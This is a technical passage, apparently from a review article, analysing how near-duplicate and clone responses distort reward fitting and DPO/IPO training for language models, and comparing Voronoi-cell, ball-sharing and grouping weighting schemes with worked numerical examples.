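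Similarity between the two responses in a single pair also affects DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training on pairs of similar responses can lower the probability of the preferred response, because DPO only requires it to gain relative to the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, the pairs that scored as most similar in the model's internal representations showed the largest drops. This effect doesn't depend on how many copies the dataset contains. The similarity score also tends to be high when the rejected response is the longer one, so it doesn't measure near-duplication alone.

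### When each round samples from the latest policy

When developers draw new candidates from each newly trained policy, near-duplicates in one round influence which responses appear in the next. Chen and colleagues study this with identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO that uses the average win rate itself as the reward. If both the candidates and the reference policy come from the latest model, the update is

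$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,e^{\beta\, w_t(y)},$$

where $w_t(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against responses drawn from $\pi_t$.

The following two rounds are a hypothetical illustration. They use the win rates from the earlier counterexample, in which a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% and c beats a 55%. At the start, the model produces c half the time. The calculation uses $\beta = 10$.

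| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Average win rate, round 1 | 51.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| Probability after round 1 | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Average win rate, round 2 | 52.9% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Probability after round 2 | 34% | 39% | 26% |

In round 1, b has the highest win rate because it does well against c, the most common opponent. That makes b more common and c less common, so in round 2 a has the highest win rate because it beats b, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. The second round partly undoes the advantage b got from the repeats of c, but b is still ahead because of its earlier gain.

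With circular preferences like these, the process may never settle. Chen and colleagues prove that a symmetric three-way cycle is always unstable if the developer replaces the reference policy with the latest model every round. Keeping the original reference policy helps. If each response beats the next 64% of the time and all candidates come from the latest policy, their condition implies persistent oscillation only when $\beta$ is above about 12. Mixing in responses from a fixed older source raises that threshold.

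Without a cycle, the feedback can reinforce itself. Suppose all annotators are of type 1 in the counterexample, so that a is best, b second and c last. Under IPO, the difference between a's and b's average win rates is

$$0.409\,(q_a + q_b) + 0.081\,q_c,$$

where $q_a$, $q_b$ and $q_c$ are the responses' shares of the candidates. With equal shares and $\beta = 10$, one round multiplies a's odds against b by about 20. An exact clone of c raises $q_c$ to a half and reduces the multiplier to about 12. As training removes c from the samples, the multiplier rises toward 60. Repeats of a bad answer therefore slow the concentration on the best one at first, and this effect fades as the bad answer disappears. DPO would keep the same reward gap throughout, because these annotators share one Bradley–Terry model.

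Chen and colleagues prove that if preferences have a clear and consistent order and the reference policy is always the latest model, the policy eventually collapses onto the top response. Their theorem excludes exact clones. If the top answer had several identically valued wordings, each round would multiply their probabilities by the same factor, so the policy would collapse onto that answer but keep the wordings in their original proportions.

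Chen and colleagues also ran the update on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated by people on several qualities. As $\beta$ or the reliance on the latest model increased, the 118 circular cases tended to oscillate more and the 4,924 consistently ordered cases tended to concentrate more. These runs applied the formula repeatedly to sets of four responses and did not train a language model. For each pair, they picked one quality at random as the basis for comparison, which can create a cycle even if no annotator's overall preferences contain one. The runs are therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for how often real training would oscillate.

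### Experiments that measured the policy

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have added near-duplicate responses to preference data and then measured the trained policy. Procaccia and colleagues added near-duplicates to descriptions of Paris but examined only the reward and did not train a policy. Zhang and colleagues trained policies to compare negatively correlated samples with independent ones, but they replaced the whole candidate set instead of adding copies to it.

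The closest experiment is in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025). They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour, and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Three-fifths of the simulated population preferred blue to red. With only those two colours in the data, the RLHF policy almost always answered blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues then added green, which everyone ranked just below red, and the policy almost always answered red.

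This is the Borda election from the first section, with blue as A, red as B and green as B′. A Bradley–Terry fit puts blue ahead of red by 0.41 without green, but red ahead of blue by about 0.31 with green. At $\beta = 10$, adding green would raise red's odds multiplier against blue from about 0.02 to 21, so one would expect a weak penalty to produce near-certainty in both runs.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the result as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but green is also a clone of red in the voting sense. It is not a near-duplicate, since everyone prefers red to green. If people had been indifferent between red and green, blue would have stayed ahead, as in the Borda election. The experiment therefore confirms that a clone can reverse a real trained policy through the reward, but it does not show that a paraphrase can.

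A direct test would add paraphrases of one answer while keeping the annotators, the reference policy and $\beta$ the same. It would also have to sum each answer's probability over all its wordings. Otherwise, an answer would seem to have become less likely if the model had only learned to phrase it in more ways.

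## Weighted maximum likelihood based on how isolated a response is

The standard fit weights every response equally, so an answer that appears in ten responses has ten times the influence of an answer that appears in one. Procaccia and colleagues proposed weighting each response in proportion to the size of the region it has to itself. An isolated response then counts for more than one with close neighbours, which share the influence of the region they occupy.

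### The estimator step by step

For a single prompt, the procedure has five steps.

1. The developer embeds every response, which places it at a point in space.
2. The developer fixes a response space $\mathcal{S}$, a region of finite volume that stands for all possible responses. The candidate set $\mathcal{M}$ is a finite sample from it.
3. Each candidate $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$, the share of $\mathcal{S}$ that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other candidate. Tied candidates split the tied region equally, so the weights always add up to one.
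4. The developer multiplies each comparison term in the loss by the weights of both responses, and each penalty term by the weight of its response.
5. The developer finds the rewards that minimise the result.

The region nearest to a point is called its Voronoi cell, so $w(y)$ is the relative volume of the cell around $y$. The objective is

$$-\sum_{y,z \in \mathcal{M}} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{M}} w(y)\,r(y)^2 .$$

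Apart from the penalty, this is the standard loss with $w$ in place of the comparison distribution $q$. With enough data, the weighted fit gives the rewards the developer would have got by drawing responses for comparison with probabilities $w$.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights on a square with sides of length 1. Three candidates sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a near-duplicate of the third then appears at (0.9, 1). The table gives the candidates' weights, and its last two columns show the weights under the same rule when the near-duplicate is closer and when it is an exact copy.

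| Candidate | Three candidates | With (0.9, 1) added | With (0.99, 1) added | With an exact copy of (1, 1) added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 | 0.371 | 0.375 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.188 |
| Added response | – | 0.395 | 0.377 | 0.188 |

If all candidates counted equally, the near-duplicate would raise the pair's combined share from a third to a half. Under the Voronoi weights, the share rises only from 0.375 to 0.420, or to 0.380 at the closer distance. It still rises slightly because the new response is now the nearest candidate to some points that were in the other two corners' cells.

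One response in the pair gets much more weight than the other unless the two are identical, a defect that Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. This has little effect on the rewards of the other candidates. They win about as often against one member of the pair as against the other, so only the pair's combined weight makes much difference.

### Ranking by weighted win rate

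Setting the derivative of the objective to zero and dividing by $w(y)$ gives, for every candidate,

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,p(y \succ z) \;=\; \lambda\, r(y) + \sum_{z} w(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the weighted average win rate of $y$. By the same argument as for the standard fit, the weighted fit ranks responses by this win rate.

When the penalty is weighted, the weight cancels, so the coefficient on the reward is $\lambda$ for both common and rare responses, and the ranking follows the win rates exactly, unlike in the standard fit. The weights always sum to one, so adding clones no longer weakens the penalty. In the earlier example where 60% of annotators prefer A to B and $\lambda = 1$, cloning both responses raised the standard fit's reward gap from 0.13 to 0.20. If A and B have equal weights, the weighted fit gives a gap of 0.08 both before and after cloning.

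Procaccia and colleagues describe the two fits as equivalent when the candidates are evenly spread over $\mathcal{S}$. With $m$ candidates, this holds only if the standard fit uses a penalty $m$ times as large, though the difference disappears when the penalty is negligible.

The weights repair the counterexample with three types of annotator. Suppose a, b and c each have a third of $\mathcal{S}$. An exact clone of c splits c's third into two sixths, and a's weighted win rate is

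$$\tfrac13(0.50) + \tfrac13(0.64) + \tfrac16(0.45) + \tfrac16(0.45) = 0.53,$$

the same as without the clone. The win rate of b stays at 0.50, so a remains first. Under the standard fit, the clone put b ahead by 53% to 51%. Any number of exact copies would leave the weighted result unchanged.

Adding a near-duplicate of one response at a fixed distance can still reverse the order of two others. Suppose a is at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (1, 1) on the square. As before, b overtakes a once c and its near-duplicates hold more than about 42.5% of the weight. With only these three responses, c has 37.5%, and a leads b by 1.6 percentage points. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) that annotators value exactly as much as c cuts the lead to about 0.15 points. If the new response is at (0.88, 1) instead, it and c together hold 42.8%, and b comes first. This is consistent with robustness to approximate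 clones, which only requires the change to be negligible when the near-duplicate is close enough.

### Why a close near-duplicate changes little

The proof that the weighted fit is robust compares the rewards before and after adding a near-duplicate $x'$ to the set at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$. It goes from one fit to the other in three steps, each changing one thing.

1. Match the weights. Keep the old candidates but give them their new weights, with $x$ holding the combined weight of $x$ and $x'$. For a fixed candidate set, the weights change by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, and so does the objective.
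2. Merge the clone. Now split $x$ into $x$ and a copy that has exactly the same win probabilities. No reward changes in this move. The two satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution, and together they carry the weight that $x$ carried alone.
3. Match the win probabilities. Give the copy the true win probabilities of $x'$. Because annotators value similar responses similarly, these differ from those of $x$ by at most $K\varepsilon/4$, and the objective again changes by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

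A small change in the objective limits the change in the rewards because the penalty makes the objective curve upward around its minimum, like a bowl. The curvature is at least $\lambda$ times the smallest weight. Near the bottom of a bowl, height grows with the square of the distance, so the bound on the rewards involves a square root. For the first move it is

$$|r_1(y) - r(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{\lambda\,\min_{z \in \mathcal{M}} w(z)}},$$

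where $r_1$ is the reward after that move and $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. To halve the guaranteed change in reward, the near-duplicate has to be four times as close. The bound is also weak for large candidate sets. Among 2,000 responses the smallest weight is at most 1/2,000, which makes the bound at least 45 times as large as it would be without that factor.

The third move has a gap. Its fit includes $x'$, so the proof needs the smallest weight in the enlarged set, but it uses the smallest weight among the old candidates. On the square, a near-duplicate at distance $\varepsilon$ along the top edge leaves the original with a weight of $\varepsilon/4$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by that weight gives a constant, so the bound no longer shrinks as the near-duplicate gets closer.

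The theorem is still true, and the win-rate equation gives a shorter proof. Take the response whose reward rises most in the third move. No other reward rose more, so its predicted win rate against each opponent can't have fallen. The right side of its equation has therefore grown by at least $\lambda$ times the rise in its reward. The left side has grown by at most $K\varepsilon/4$, which means that the rise is at most $K\varepsilon/(4\lambda)$. The same reasoning limits the largest fall. Applying it to the first move as well gives

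$$|r'(y) - r(y)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\sum_{z \in \mathcal{M}} |w_1(z) - w(z)| + \frac{K\varepsilon}{4}\right),$$

where $w_1$ are the weights from the first move. The square root and the smallest weight have both gone. The rewards of $x$ and $x'$ themselves differ by at most $K\varepsilon/(4\lambda)$.

When (0.9, 1) is added to the square, the changes in weight sum to 0.09. With $K = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, no reward can move by more than 0.14. That isn't negligible, since a penalty this strong keeps all rewards between −1 and 1. If the penalty is ten times weaker, the bound is ten times larger. A light penalty therefore gives developers a much weaker guarantee at any given distance, although the actual change may be well below the bound.

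### Choosing the response space

The weighted fit gives every part of $\mathcal{S}$ equal influence. Procaccia and colleagues prove that its objective equals an estimate of what the objective would be if annotators had compared every pair of responses in $\mathcal{S}$. The estimate uses the nearest candidate's record for each missing response. A response's weighted win rate therefore estimates how often it would beat an opponent drawn at random from $\mathcal{S}$.

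This is a reasonable target only if $\mathcal{S}$ contains the responses that matter, in sensible proportions. Suppose the developer extends the square upward into a rectangle of width 1 and height 2. The three candidates stay at their corners of the original square, but all the new space is nearest to the one at (1, 1), so its weight rises from 37.5% to 69%. If a, b and c are at the corners as before, b now comes first, even though the developer has added no candidates and collected no new annotations.

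In the London example, the weight of the Brighton responses would depend on how much of the embedding space is nearest to a Brighton response. That volume has no obvious connection to how much Brighton should count. A developer could defend a particular choice of $\mathcal{S}$, but only with reasons from outside the method.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that the choice is arbitrary and that the weights depend heavily on it. Halpern and colleagues, three of whom designed the estimator, accept this dependence. They describe the guarantee as relative to a fixed geometry, so the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify which responses count as close. If an embedding model places a response with the correct dose and one with a wrong dose at almost the same point, the two will share weight regardless of how annotators judged them.

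### The "Describe Paris" study

The paper's only experiment with the estimator uses one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini generated the responses and simulated the annotators. Procaccia and colleagues told the model how much each type of annotator cared about three topics.

| Annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (40%) | Romance | Art | Food |
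| Type 2 (30%) | Food | Romance | Art |
| Type 3 (30%) | Art | Food | Romance |

These are the preferences of the counterexample, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. For each comparison in the first dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random from the three, possibly the same one twice, and had the model write a short description of Paris focused on each. They then drew an annotator type and asked the model, in that role, which description it preferred. For the second dataset, they drew from four topics, adding "restaurants" as a clone of food. Each dataset has 1,000 comparisons.

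If the simulated annotators always chose by topic and treated restaurants as food, romance's average win rate would fall from 53% in the first dataset to 50% in the second, and art's would rise from 50% to 55%. As expected from these win rates, romance had the highest average reward under the standard fit in the first dataset, and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted fit, each topic's average reward was about the same in both datasets, and romance had the highest in both.

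According to the appendix, they trained the reward models on descriptions embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce each embedding to 1,500 numbers. A small neural network with hidden layers of 32 units turned those numbers into a reward. It trained for 500 steps on batches of 512 comparisons, and the results are averages over 20 training runs.

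To compute the weights, the researchers took $\mathcal{S}$ to be the unit cube in the space of these 1,500 numbers, sampled 100,000 random points in it, and counted how many fell nearest to each response. Because much of the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer, they repeated the analysis with a space in which each coordinate is within a factor of two of one they had observed. Romance again came first both with and without the clones.

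The study shows that the effect predicted for free-standing rewards also occurs when a neural network learns the rewards from text, and when the annotators don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. But the researchers picked the topics and annotator types to produce the effect, and they doubt that answers to a plain request to describe Paris would divide so sharply by topic.

They also write that the datasets are too large for the change under the standard fit to be only random variation, which is somewhat too confident. If the annotators choose by topic, the expected lead of romance over art goes from plus 3 percentage points to minus 5, a change of 8 points with a sampling error of about 4. A change of about two standard errors in the predicted direction is decent evidence, but the 20 runs don't add to it because they repeat only the training, not the collection of comparisons.

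The robustness theorem doesn't explain the stable result either. "Restaurants" is a related topic, and every description is a new text, so the added responses aren't arbitrarily close to existing ones. The researchers also ran the principal component analysis separately on each dataset, so the cube covers a different part of the original embedding space when the clones are included, whereas the theorem keeps $\mathcal{S}$ fixed.

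The preprint introduces the study as a case where the weighted fit "performs better", while the published version says the fit is "more robust". The second description is more accurate because the study measures whether the rewards stay the same and has no independent standard for whether romance or art should come first.

### When most pairs are never compared

The theorem assumes that the recorded win rate for every pair of candidates equals the true one. A prompt with 100 responses has 4,950 pairs, so even 20 judgments per pair would take 99,000 labels. In the Paris study, 1,000 comparisons of freshly written texts involve 2,000 responses, which form about two million pairs. Annotators judged one in two thousand of those pairs, once each.

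Statisticians have found methods that need fewer comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reviews this work and cites a procedure that recovers the strengths of $N$ competitors from on the order of $N \log^3 N$ comparisons. For 2,000 responses, that is nearly 900,000 comparisons, ignoring any constant factor. The review adds that such results don't carry over directly to reward models, where one network has to score every combination of prompt and response.

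The Paris reward model could learn from so little data only because the network gives similar rewards to similar embeddings, so what it learns about one description of food applies to the others. Two near-duplicates would therefore get similar rewards with or without the weights, and the weights mainly affect how much a group of responses influences the rest.

Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping responses by shared features into "meta-alternatives", each of which would have many comparisons. They leave open how the choice of groups affects either fit. Some groups could still be near-duplicates of each other, and the weights would then apply to them. A developer who could reliably group responses by answer might count each group once and have less need for cell volumes. If the grouping is unreliable, a response that moves from one group to another changes both groups' recorded win rates,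 and the theorem doesn't cover such changes.

Most large preference datasets are harder still, because they contain many prompts with only two responses each. If the developer computes weights within each prompt, the two weights are $w$ and $1-w$, and the single comparison counts in proportion to $w(1-w)$. This changes how much the prompt affects the network's training but does not correct for an answer that recurs across thousands of similar prompts.

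The alternative is to embed each prompt together with its response and compute the weights over the whole dataset. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar theoretical results if the candidates are prompt-response pairs and annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. But an ordinary response would then get a large weight if its prompt was unusual. A developer would have to decide whether rare prompts should count for more.

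### Volumes in a high-dimensional embedding

Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where volume behaves differently than it does on a square. *On the shape of the typical Poisson-Voronoi cell in high dimensions* (Irlbeck, Kabluchko and Müller, 2025) cites a proof that when points are scattered evenly at random, almost all their cells have nearly the same volume once the dimension is high. The weights are then nearly equal, which is correct for evenly scattered responses. The same line of work shows that most of a cell's volume lies far from its centre, near the surface of a ball. A typical point in $\mathcal{S}$ is therefore not very similar to the candidate whose record is used to represent it.

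Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2015) proved a related result for unevenly scattered points in *On the measure of Voronoi cells*. They considered points drawn independently from any density and studied the probability that a new draw falls in a given cell. As the number of points grows, the distribution of this probability stops depending on where the cell is, and its relative variation falls exponentially with the dimension. If a developer measured cells by the model's own output distribution instead of by volume, nearly all responses would get the same weight and the correction would vanish.

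A cell should have about twice the volume where responses are half as dense, which is the correction the estimator is meant to make. But this holds when there are enough candidates for the density to be almost constant across each cell, and 2,000 responses in 1,500 dimensions are too few.

A rough calculation for the London example suggests how much correction would remain. Suppose 60 responses recommend Brighton, 20 Oxford and 20 Bath, all in different wordings. Suppose also that the squared distance between two responses is twice as large when they recommend different towns as when they recommend the same one, as with cosine similarities of 0.70 and 0.85. If the space is high-dimensional and extends equally in all directions around the responses, the Brighton responses get about 45% of the total weight, which is less than their 60% share of the candidates but well above a third. This is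 because the 60 wordings are far enough apart that each takes up some space that would otherwise go to Oxford or Bath responses.

A separate problem is that random points in the Paris study's cube may be far from all the responses. Principal component analysis centres the responses on the origin, and OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so the responses should all lie within about 1 of the origin. If the cube runs from 0 to 1 along each of its 1,500 axes, like the square in the example, a random point in it is about 22 from the origin. At that distance, the nearest response is mainly the one that extends furthest in the direction of the point. The random points all lie in broadly similar directions, along the diagonal of the cube.

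Most of the weight would then go to responses that point in that direction, and the weights would depend little on which responses are isolated. The rewards could still be stable, because near-duplicates would still share a cell. The second choice of $\mathcal{S}$ avoids the most extreme distances, but it seems to allow each coordinate to come from a different response, so it too would consist mostly of combinations of coordinates that no text has.

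Estimating the volumes also adds noise. With 100,000 random points and about 2,000 responses, an average response gets 50 points, which gives its weight a standard error of about 14%. A response whose true weight is below 1 in 100,000 will often get no points. Its estimated weight is then zero, and if each response in the dataset appears in only one comparison, that comparison drops out of the loss. More random points would reduce this error but wouldn't make the volumes more meaningful.

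### Large weights for odd responses

Isolated responses get more weight, but a response may be isolated because it is rare and valuable or because something went wrong. For example, in a one-dimensional space from 0 to 1, nine sensible responses might be spread from 0 to 0.2, with an off-topic tenth at 1. The tenth is the nearest response to every point above 0.6, so it gets 40% of the weight, compared with 10% when all responses count equally.

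If everyone rejects the tenth response, 40% of each sensible response's weighted win rate comes from beating an opponent that any answer would beat, so the comparisons among the sensible responses count for less. If annotators disagree about the tenth response, the harm can be greater, because the sensible response that does best against it gains a large advantage. A single unusual response can thus distort the weighted fit in the same way that adding many copies of one response distorts the standard fit.

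With this weighting, flooding the dataset with copies no longer works well, because the copies share one cell. But an attacker could write one strange response, far from all the others, that the favoured answer beats easily and its main rival doesn't. Procaccia and colleagues argue that a fit robust to near-duplicates is more robust to manipulation, which is right for manipulation by copying.

Large weights also make the rewards depend on fewer judgments. Each comparison is weighted by the product of its two responses' weights, so a comparison between two responses with ten times the average weight counts a hundred times as much as one between two responses of average weight. If each response appears in only one comparison, one annotator's judgment can outweigh those of many others. A developer could cap the weights or remove off-topic responses first, but a cap would also reduce the influence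 of rare answers that deserve large weights.

### Later work and human data

No published experiment appears to have fitted this estimator to human preferences or used it to train a policy. Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey restates the theorem in its discussion of clones but cites no further test. The published version of the original paper says the method needs more study before anyone deploys it and leaves the comparison of weighting schemes to future work.

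*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) cites the estimator and proposes a stronger goal, that preference learning should implicitly use composition-consistent voting rules. These rules also determine which clone should win. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper gives no training method for it.

The nearest work on human data is *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which trains Bradley–Terry reward models on weighted comparisons and reports that weighting helps on real human preference data in a variety of settings. It weights whole comparisons from mixed sources to do well on a chosen target dataset, and the weights don't depend on how much space surrounds a response. The results show that weighted reward training is practical on human data, but they aren't evidence for weights based on Voronoi cells.

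A direct test could start with Community Alignment, because many of its prompts have judgments from at least ten people. Its candidate sets have only four responses, so researchers would have to add paraphrases and collect new judgments on them. They could then fit both versions with and without the paraphrases, under several choices of $\mathcal{S}$, and check the rewards against held-out comparisons.

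## Other ways to share weight among near-duplicates

A developer can use any weights that add up to one in the same loss, not just those from Voronoi cells, and the fit will still rank responses by their weighted average win rates. The alternatives differ in how much the weights change when a near-duplicate appears and in which responses lose weight to it.

### Requirements for a weighting rule

Berriaud and Wattenhofer came to the problem from benchmarks. A benchmark averages a model's scores over many tasks, so if several tasks are nearly the same, the average favours models that happen to be good at them. They treat the tasks as points with a distance between them and look for a rule that gives any finite set of points a sensible set of weights. Stated for responses instead of tasks, their main requirements are:

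- Positivity: every response gets some weight.
- Symmetry: if two responses could swap places, perhaps along with others, without changing any of the distances in the set, they get equal weights. Exact clones therefore always get equal weights.
- Fairness among near-clones: two responses that are close enough get nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: moving each response slightly, without adding or removing any, changes each weight only slightly.
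- Locality: adding a near-clone of a response barely changes the weights of responses beyond a chosen distance from it.

Voronoi weights break fairness and continuity. In the square example, the original's weight jumps when its near-duplicate becomes an exact copy. Berriaud and Wattenhofer give another example on the same square, with three responses spaced a tiny distance $\delta$ apart along the middle of the bottom edge. The outer two have almost half the weight each. If a fourth response is added at distance $\delta$ above the middle one, it gets about 75% of the weight, and the outer two drop to about 12.5% each, however small $\delta$ is.

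These jumps matter most when each response appears in only one comparison. Four annotators may have judged four almost identical responses, and whose judgment counts then depends on a difference in wording too small to notice.

### Sharing the space around each response

To avoid these jumps, Berriaud and Wattenhofer replace the cells with balls of a fixed radius $r$. Every point in the embedding space that lies within $r$ of at least one response has one vote, and splits it equally among all the responses within $r$ of it. (These voters are points in space, not annotators.) A response's weight is its share of all the votes:

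$$w_r(x) = \frac{1}{V}\int_{B_r(x)} \frac{dz}{n(z)},$$

where $B_r(x)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, $n(z)$ is the number of responses within $r$ of the point $z$, and $V$ is the volume that all the balls cover together. Two close responses have almost the same ball, so they get almost the same weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the rule meets all five requirements in ordinary Euclidean space, with $2r$ as the distance in the locality requirement. No weight can fall below $1/m^2$ in a set of $m$ responses, whereas a Voronoi weight can be arbitrarily small.

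Computing the weights exactly could mean measuring up to $2^m$ overlapping regions, so they estimate them with random points:

1. For each response, draw $k$ random points from its ball.
2. For each point, count the responses within $r$ of it and take one divided by the count.
3. Average the $k$ results.
4. Divide each response's average by the sum of the averages for all responses.

In $n$ dimensions this takes on the order of $nkm^2$ operations. The number of points doesn't depend on the dimension, but the accuracy guarantee requires it to grow roughly with $m^2$. For 100 responses, it takes about 415 million points per response to be 95% sure that every weight is within 0.01 of its true value. An error of 0.01 is as large as the average weight. The 415 million is a worst-case figure, and far fewer points would probably be enough in practice.

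The developer now has to choose only a radius, not a response space. But the rule doesn't solve the problem of odd responses. In the earlier example of nine sensible responses between 0 and 0.2 and an off-topic one at 1, the off-topic response had 40% of the Voronoi weight. Under this rule with $r = 0.1$, it still gets a third of the weight.

### Fair shares or a fixed total

Berriaud and Wattenhofer considered requiring a group of near-clones to keep the same total weight however many members it has. They dropped this requirement because, together with symmetry, it contradicts fairness among near-clones.

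Their example has four responses. One is alone, and the other three, which we can call u, v and v′, are close together at a distance of about 1 from it. If the three were a single point, there would be two symmetric points with half the weight each. So as the three move together, their total must approach a half. How they divide it depends on how they come together:

- Suppose v and v′ are much closer to each other than to u. They then count as one point, which is symmetric with u, so u gets half of the group's weight. As the group shrinks, u's weight approaches 1/4, and v and v′ approach 1/8 each.
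- Suppose instead that the three form an equilateral triangle, with each corner equally far from the lone response. By symmetry each gets a third of the group's weight, so u's weight approaches 1/6.

Both arrangements can be arbitrarily close to the same two points, and therefore to each other, yet u's weight is 1/4 in one and 1/6 in the other. In the first arrangement, u also gets twice the weight of v even as the distance between them shrinks to zero. A weighting rule cannot keep both the fixed total and the fair shares. Berriaud and Wattenhofer kept the fair shares and accepted locality, which protects only responses that are far enough away.

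That may be the right choice for benchmark tasks, but it is probably the wrong one for reward learning, because the rewards of other answers depend on a group's total weight and hardly at all on how that weight is divided among its members.

### When a clone takes weight from a different answer

Suppose the candidate set contains two different responses, x and y, less than $2r$ apart, so that their balls overlap. In the overlap, each gets half of every vote. Now add a clone of x. Three responses share the overlap, and y's part of each vote there falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the overlap is a fraction $\rho$ of one ball, y's weight falls from 1/2 to

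$$\frac{(1-\rho) + \rho/3}{2-\rho},$$

which is 44% when $\rho = 1/2$. A near-clone has almost the same effect as an exact one, so the loss doesn't shrink to zero as the clone gets closer to x.

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a general measure of how much two responses reduce each other's share of the votes. When $k$ responses split a vote equally, removing one gives each of the others an extra $1/(k(k-1))$ of the vote. This gain is 1/6 for three responses and 1/90 for ten, so a clone reduces its neighbours' shares most when few responses overlap.

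The lost weight can reverse a learned ranking. In the counterexample with three types of annotator, b overtakes a once c and its copies hold more than about 42.5% of the weight. In the table, a, b and c are at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane with side length $r$, and exact copies of c are added. The last column shows a's weighted win rate minus b's.

| Copies of c, including the original | Combined weight of the copies | Lead of a over b (percentage points) |
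|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 37.9% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 40.3% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 41.9% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 42.9% | −0.1 |
| Unlimited | 48.7% | −2.1 |

With a negligible penalty on large rewards, a single added copy halves a's lead in reward, from about 0.12 to 0.06. A near-duplicate of c would have almost the same effect however close it was to c, so ball-sharing with a fixed radius isn't robust to approximate clones. The theorem for Voronoi weights doesn't extend to it because the proof relies on the original and the near-duplicate together keeping almost exactly the weight that the original had alone.

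The leak disappears if different answers are always more than $2r$ apart, because their balls then don't overlap and a clone of x only divides the votes that x already had. The developer has to choose $r$ by judging how far apart different answers are. Setting $r$ to just under half the smallest distance in the candidate set doesn't work, because when a near-duplicate arrives, its distance from the original becomes the smallest, $r$ shrinks with it, and every response gets equal weight again.

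In a text embedding, even the right judgment may not help much. In the earlier version of the London example, two responses about the same town had a cosine similarity of 0.85 and two about different towns 0.70, which correspond to distances of 0.55 and 0.77. With a radius of 0.38, the balls around responses about different towns don't overlap. But with 1,500 dimensions, as in the Paris study, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the balls around two responses about the same town also share almost none of their volume. To share half of it at that radius, the responses would have to be about 0.013 apart, a cosine similarity above 0.9999. At a radius of about 16, the balls around two responses about the same town share half their volume, but those around responses about different towns share about a third.

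### Merging and grouping

A simpler remedy that doesn't use volume is to sort the responses into groups that give the same answer, give every group the same weight, and divide each group's weight equally among its responses. In the London example, any grouping cutoff between 0.70 and 0.85 would give each town exactly a third of the weight, which neither kind of volume weighting does in so many dimensions.

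*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), a paper on estimating models' uncertainty, groups responses in a typical way. The first response seeds a group, and every response whose similarity to the seed reaches the cutoff joins it. The first response still ungrouped seeds the next group, and so on until every response has a group.

The result can depend on the order in which the model wrote the responses. Suppose the similarity cutoff is 0.85, and response y has a similarity of 0.91 to both x and z, which have a similarity of 0.70 to each other. If y comes first, all three form one group, and a fourth, unrelated response gets half the weight. If x comes first, x and y form one group and z forms another, so the fourth response gets a third of the weight.

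Similarity isn't transitive, which is a problem for grouping responses by meaning. Response x can be similar to y, and y to z, when x isn't similar to z. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that such grouping assumes a transitive relation in which two responses are either the same or not. One common test counts two responses as the same if each logically implies the other. This avoids a numerical cutoff but can be too strict for chatbot responses. It would separate "Go to Brighton for the beach" from "go to Brighton", because the first implies the second but not the reverse.

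A cutoff also makes the weights jump, so a small change in similarity can reverse a ranking. Suppose a paraphrase of c is added to the earlier example, where a, b and c are each in their own group. If its similarity to c is 0.851, it joins c's group, the three groups keep a third of the weight each, and a leads b by 3.0 percentage points. If the similarity is 0.849, it forms a fourth group, the two versions of c together get half the weight, and b leads a by 2.5 points. Moving the cutoff only changes which paraphrases cause the jump, and sampled responses have a wide range of similarities.

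The leak from the ball-sharing scheme still occurs inside a group. If x and z are the only two members of a group, adding a copy of x cuts z's share of the group's weight from a half to a third. This is harmless when annotators value x and z equally, but a generous cutoff will group some responses that annotators value differently.

Developers can instead ask a language model to group the responses. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of models' answers to medical questions, used GPT-5-mini to group answers by their core clinical idea and checked 50 of the groups by hand. It notes that several groupings may be equally valid, depending on the level of abstraction. A reasonable grouping was enough for that study to measure uncertainty, but a reward fit is more demanding because each extra group takes weight from the rest. If the beach and the Royal Pavilion count as two answers instead of one trip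 to Brighton, the other answers lose weight.

### Averaging over thresholds

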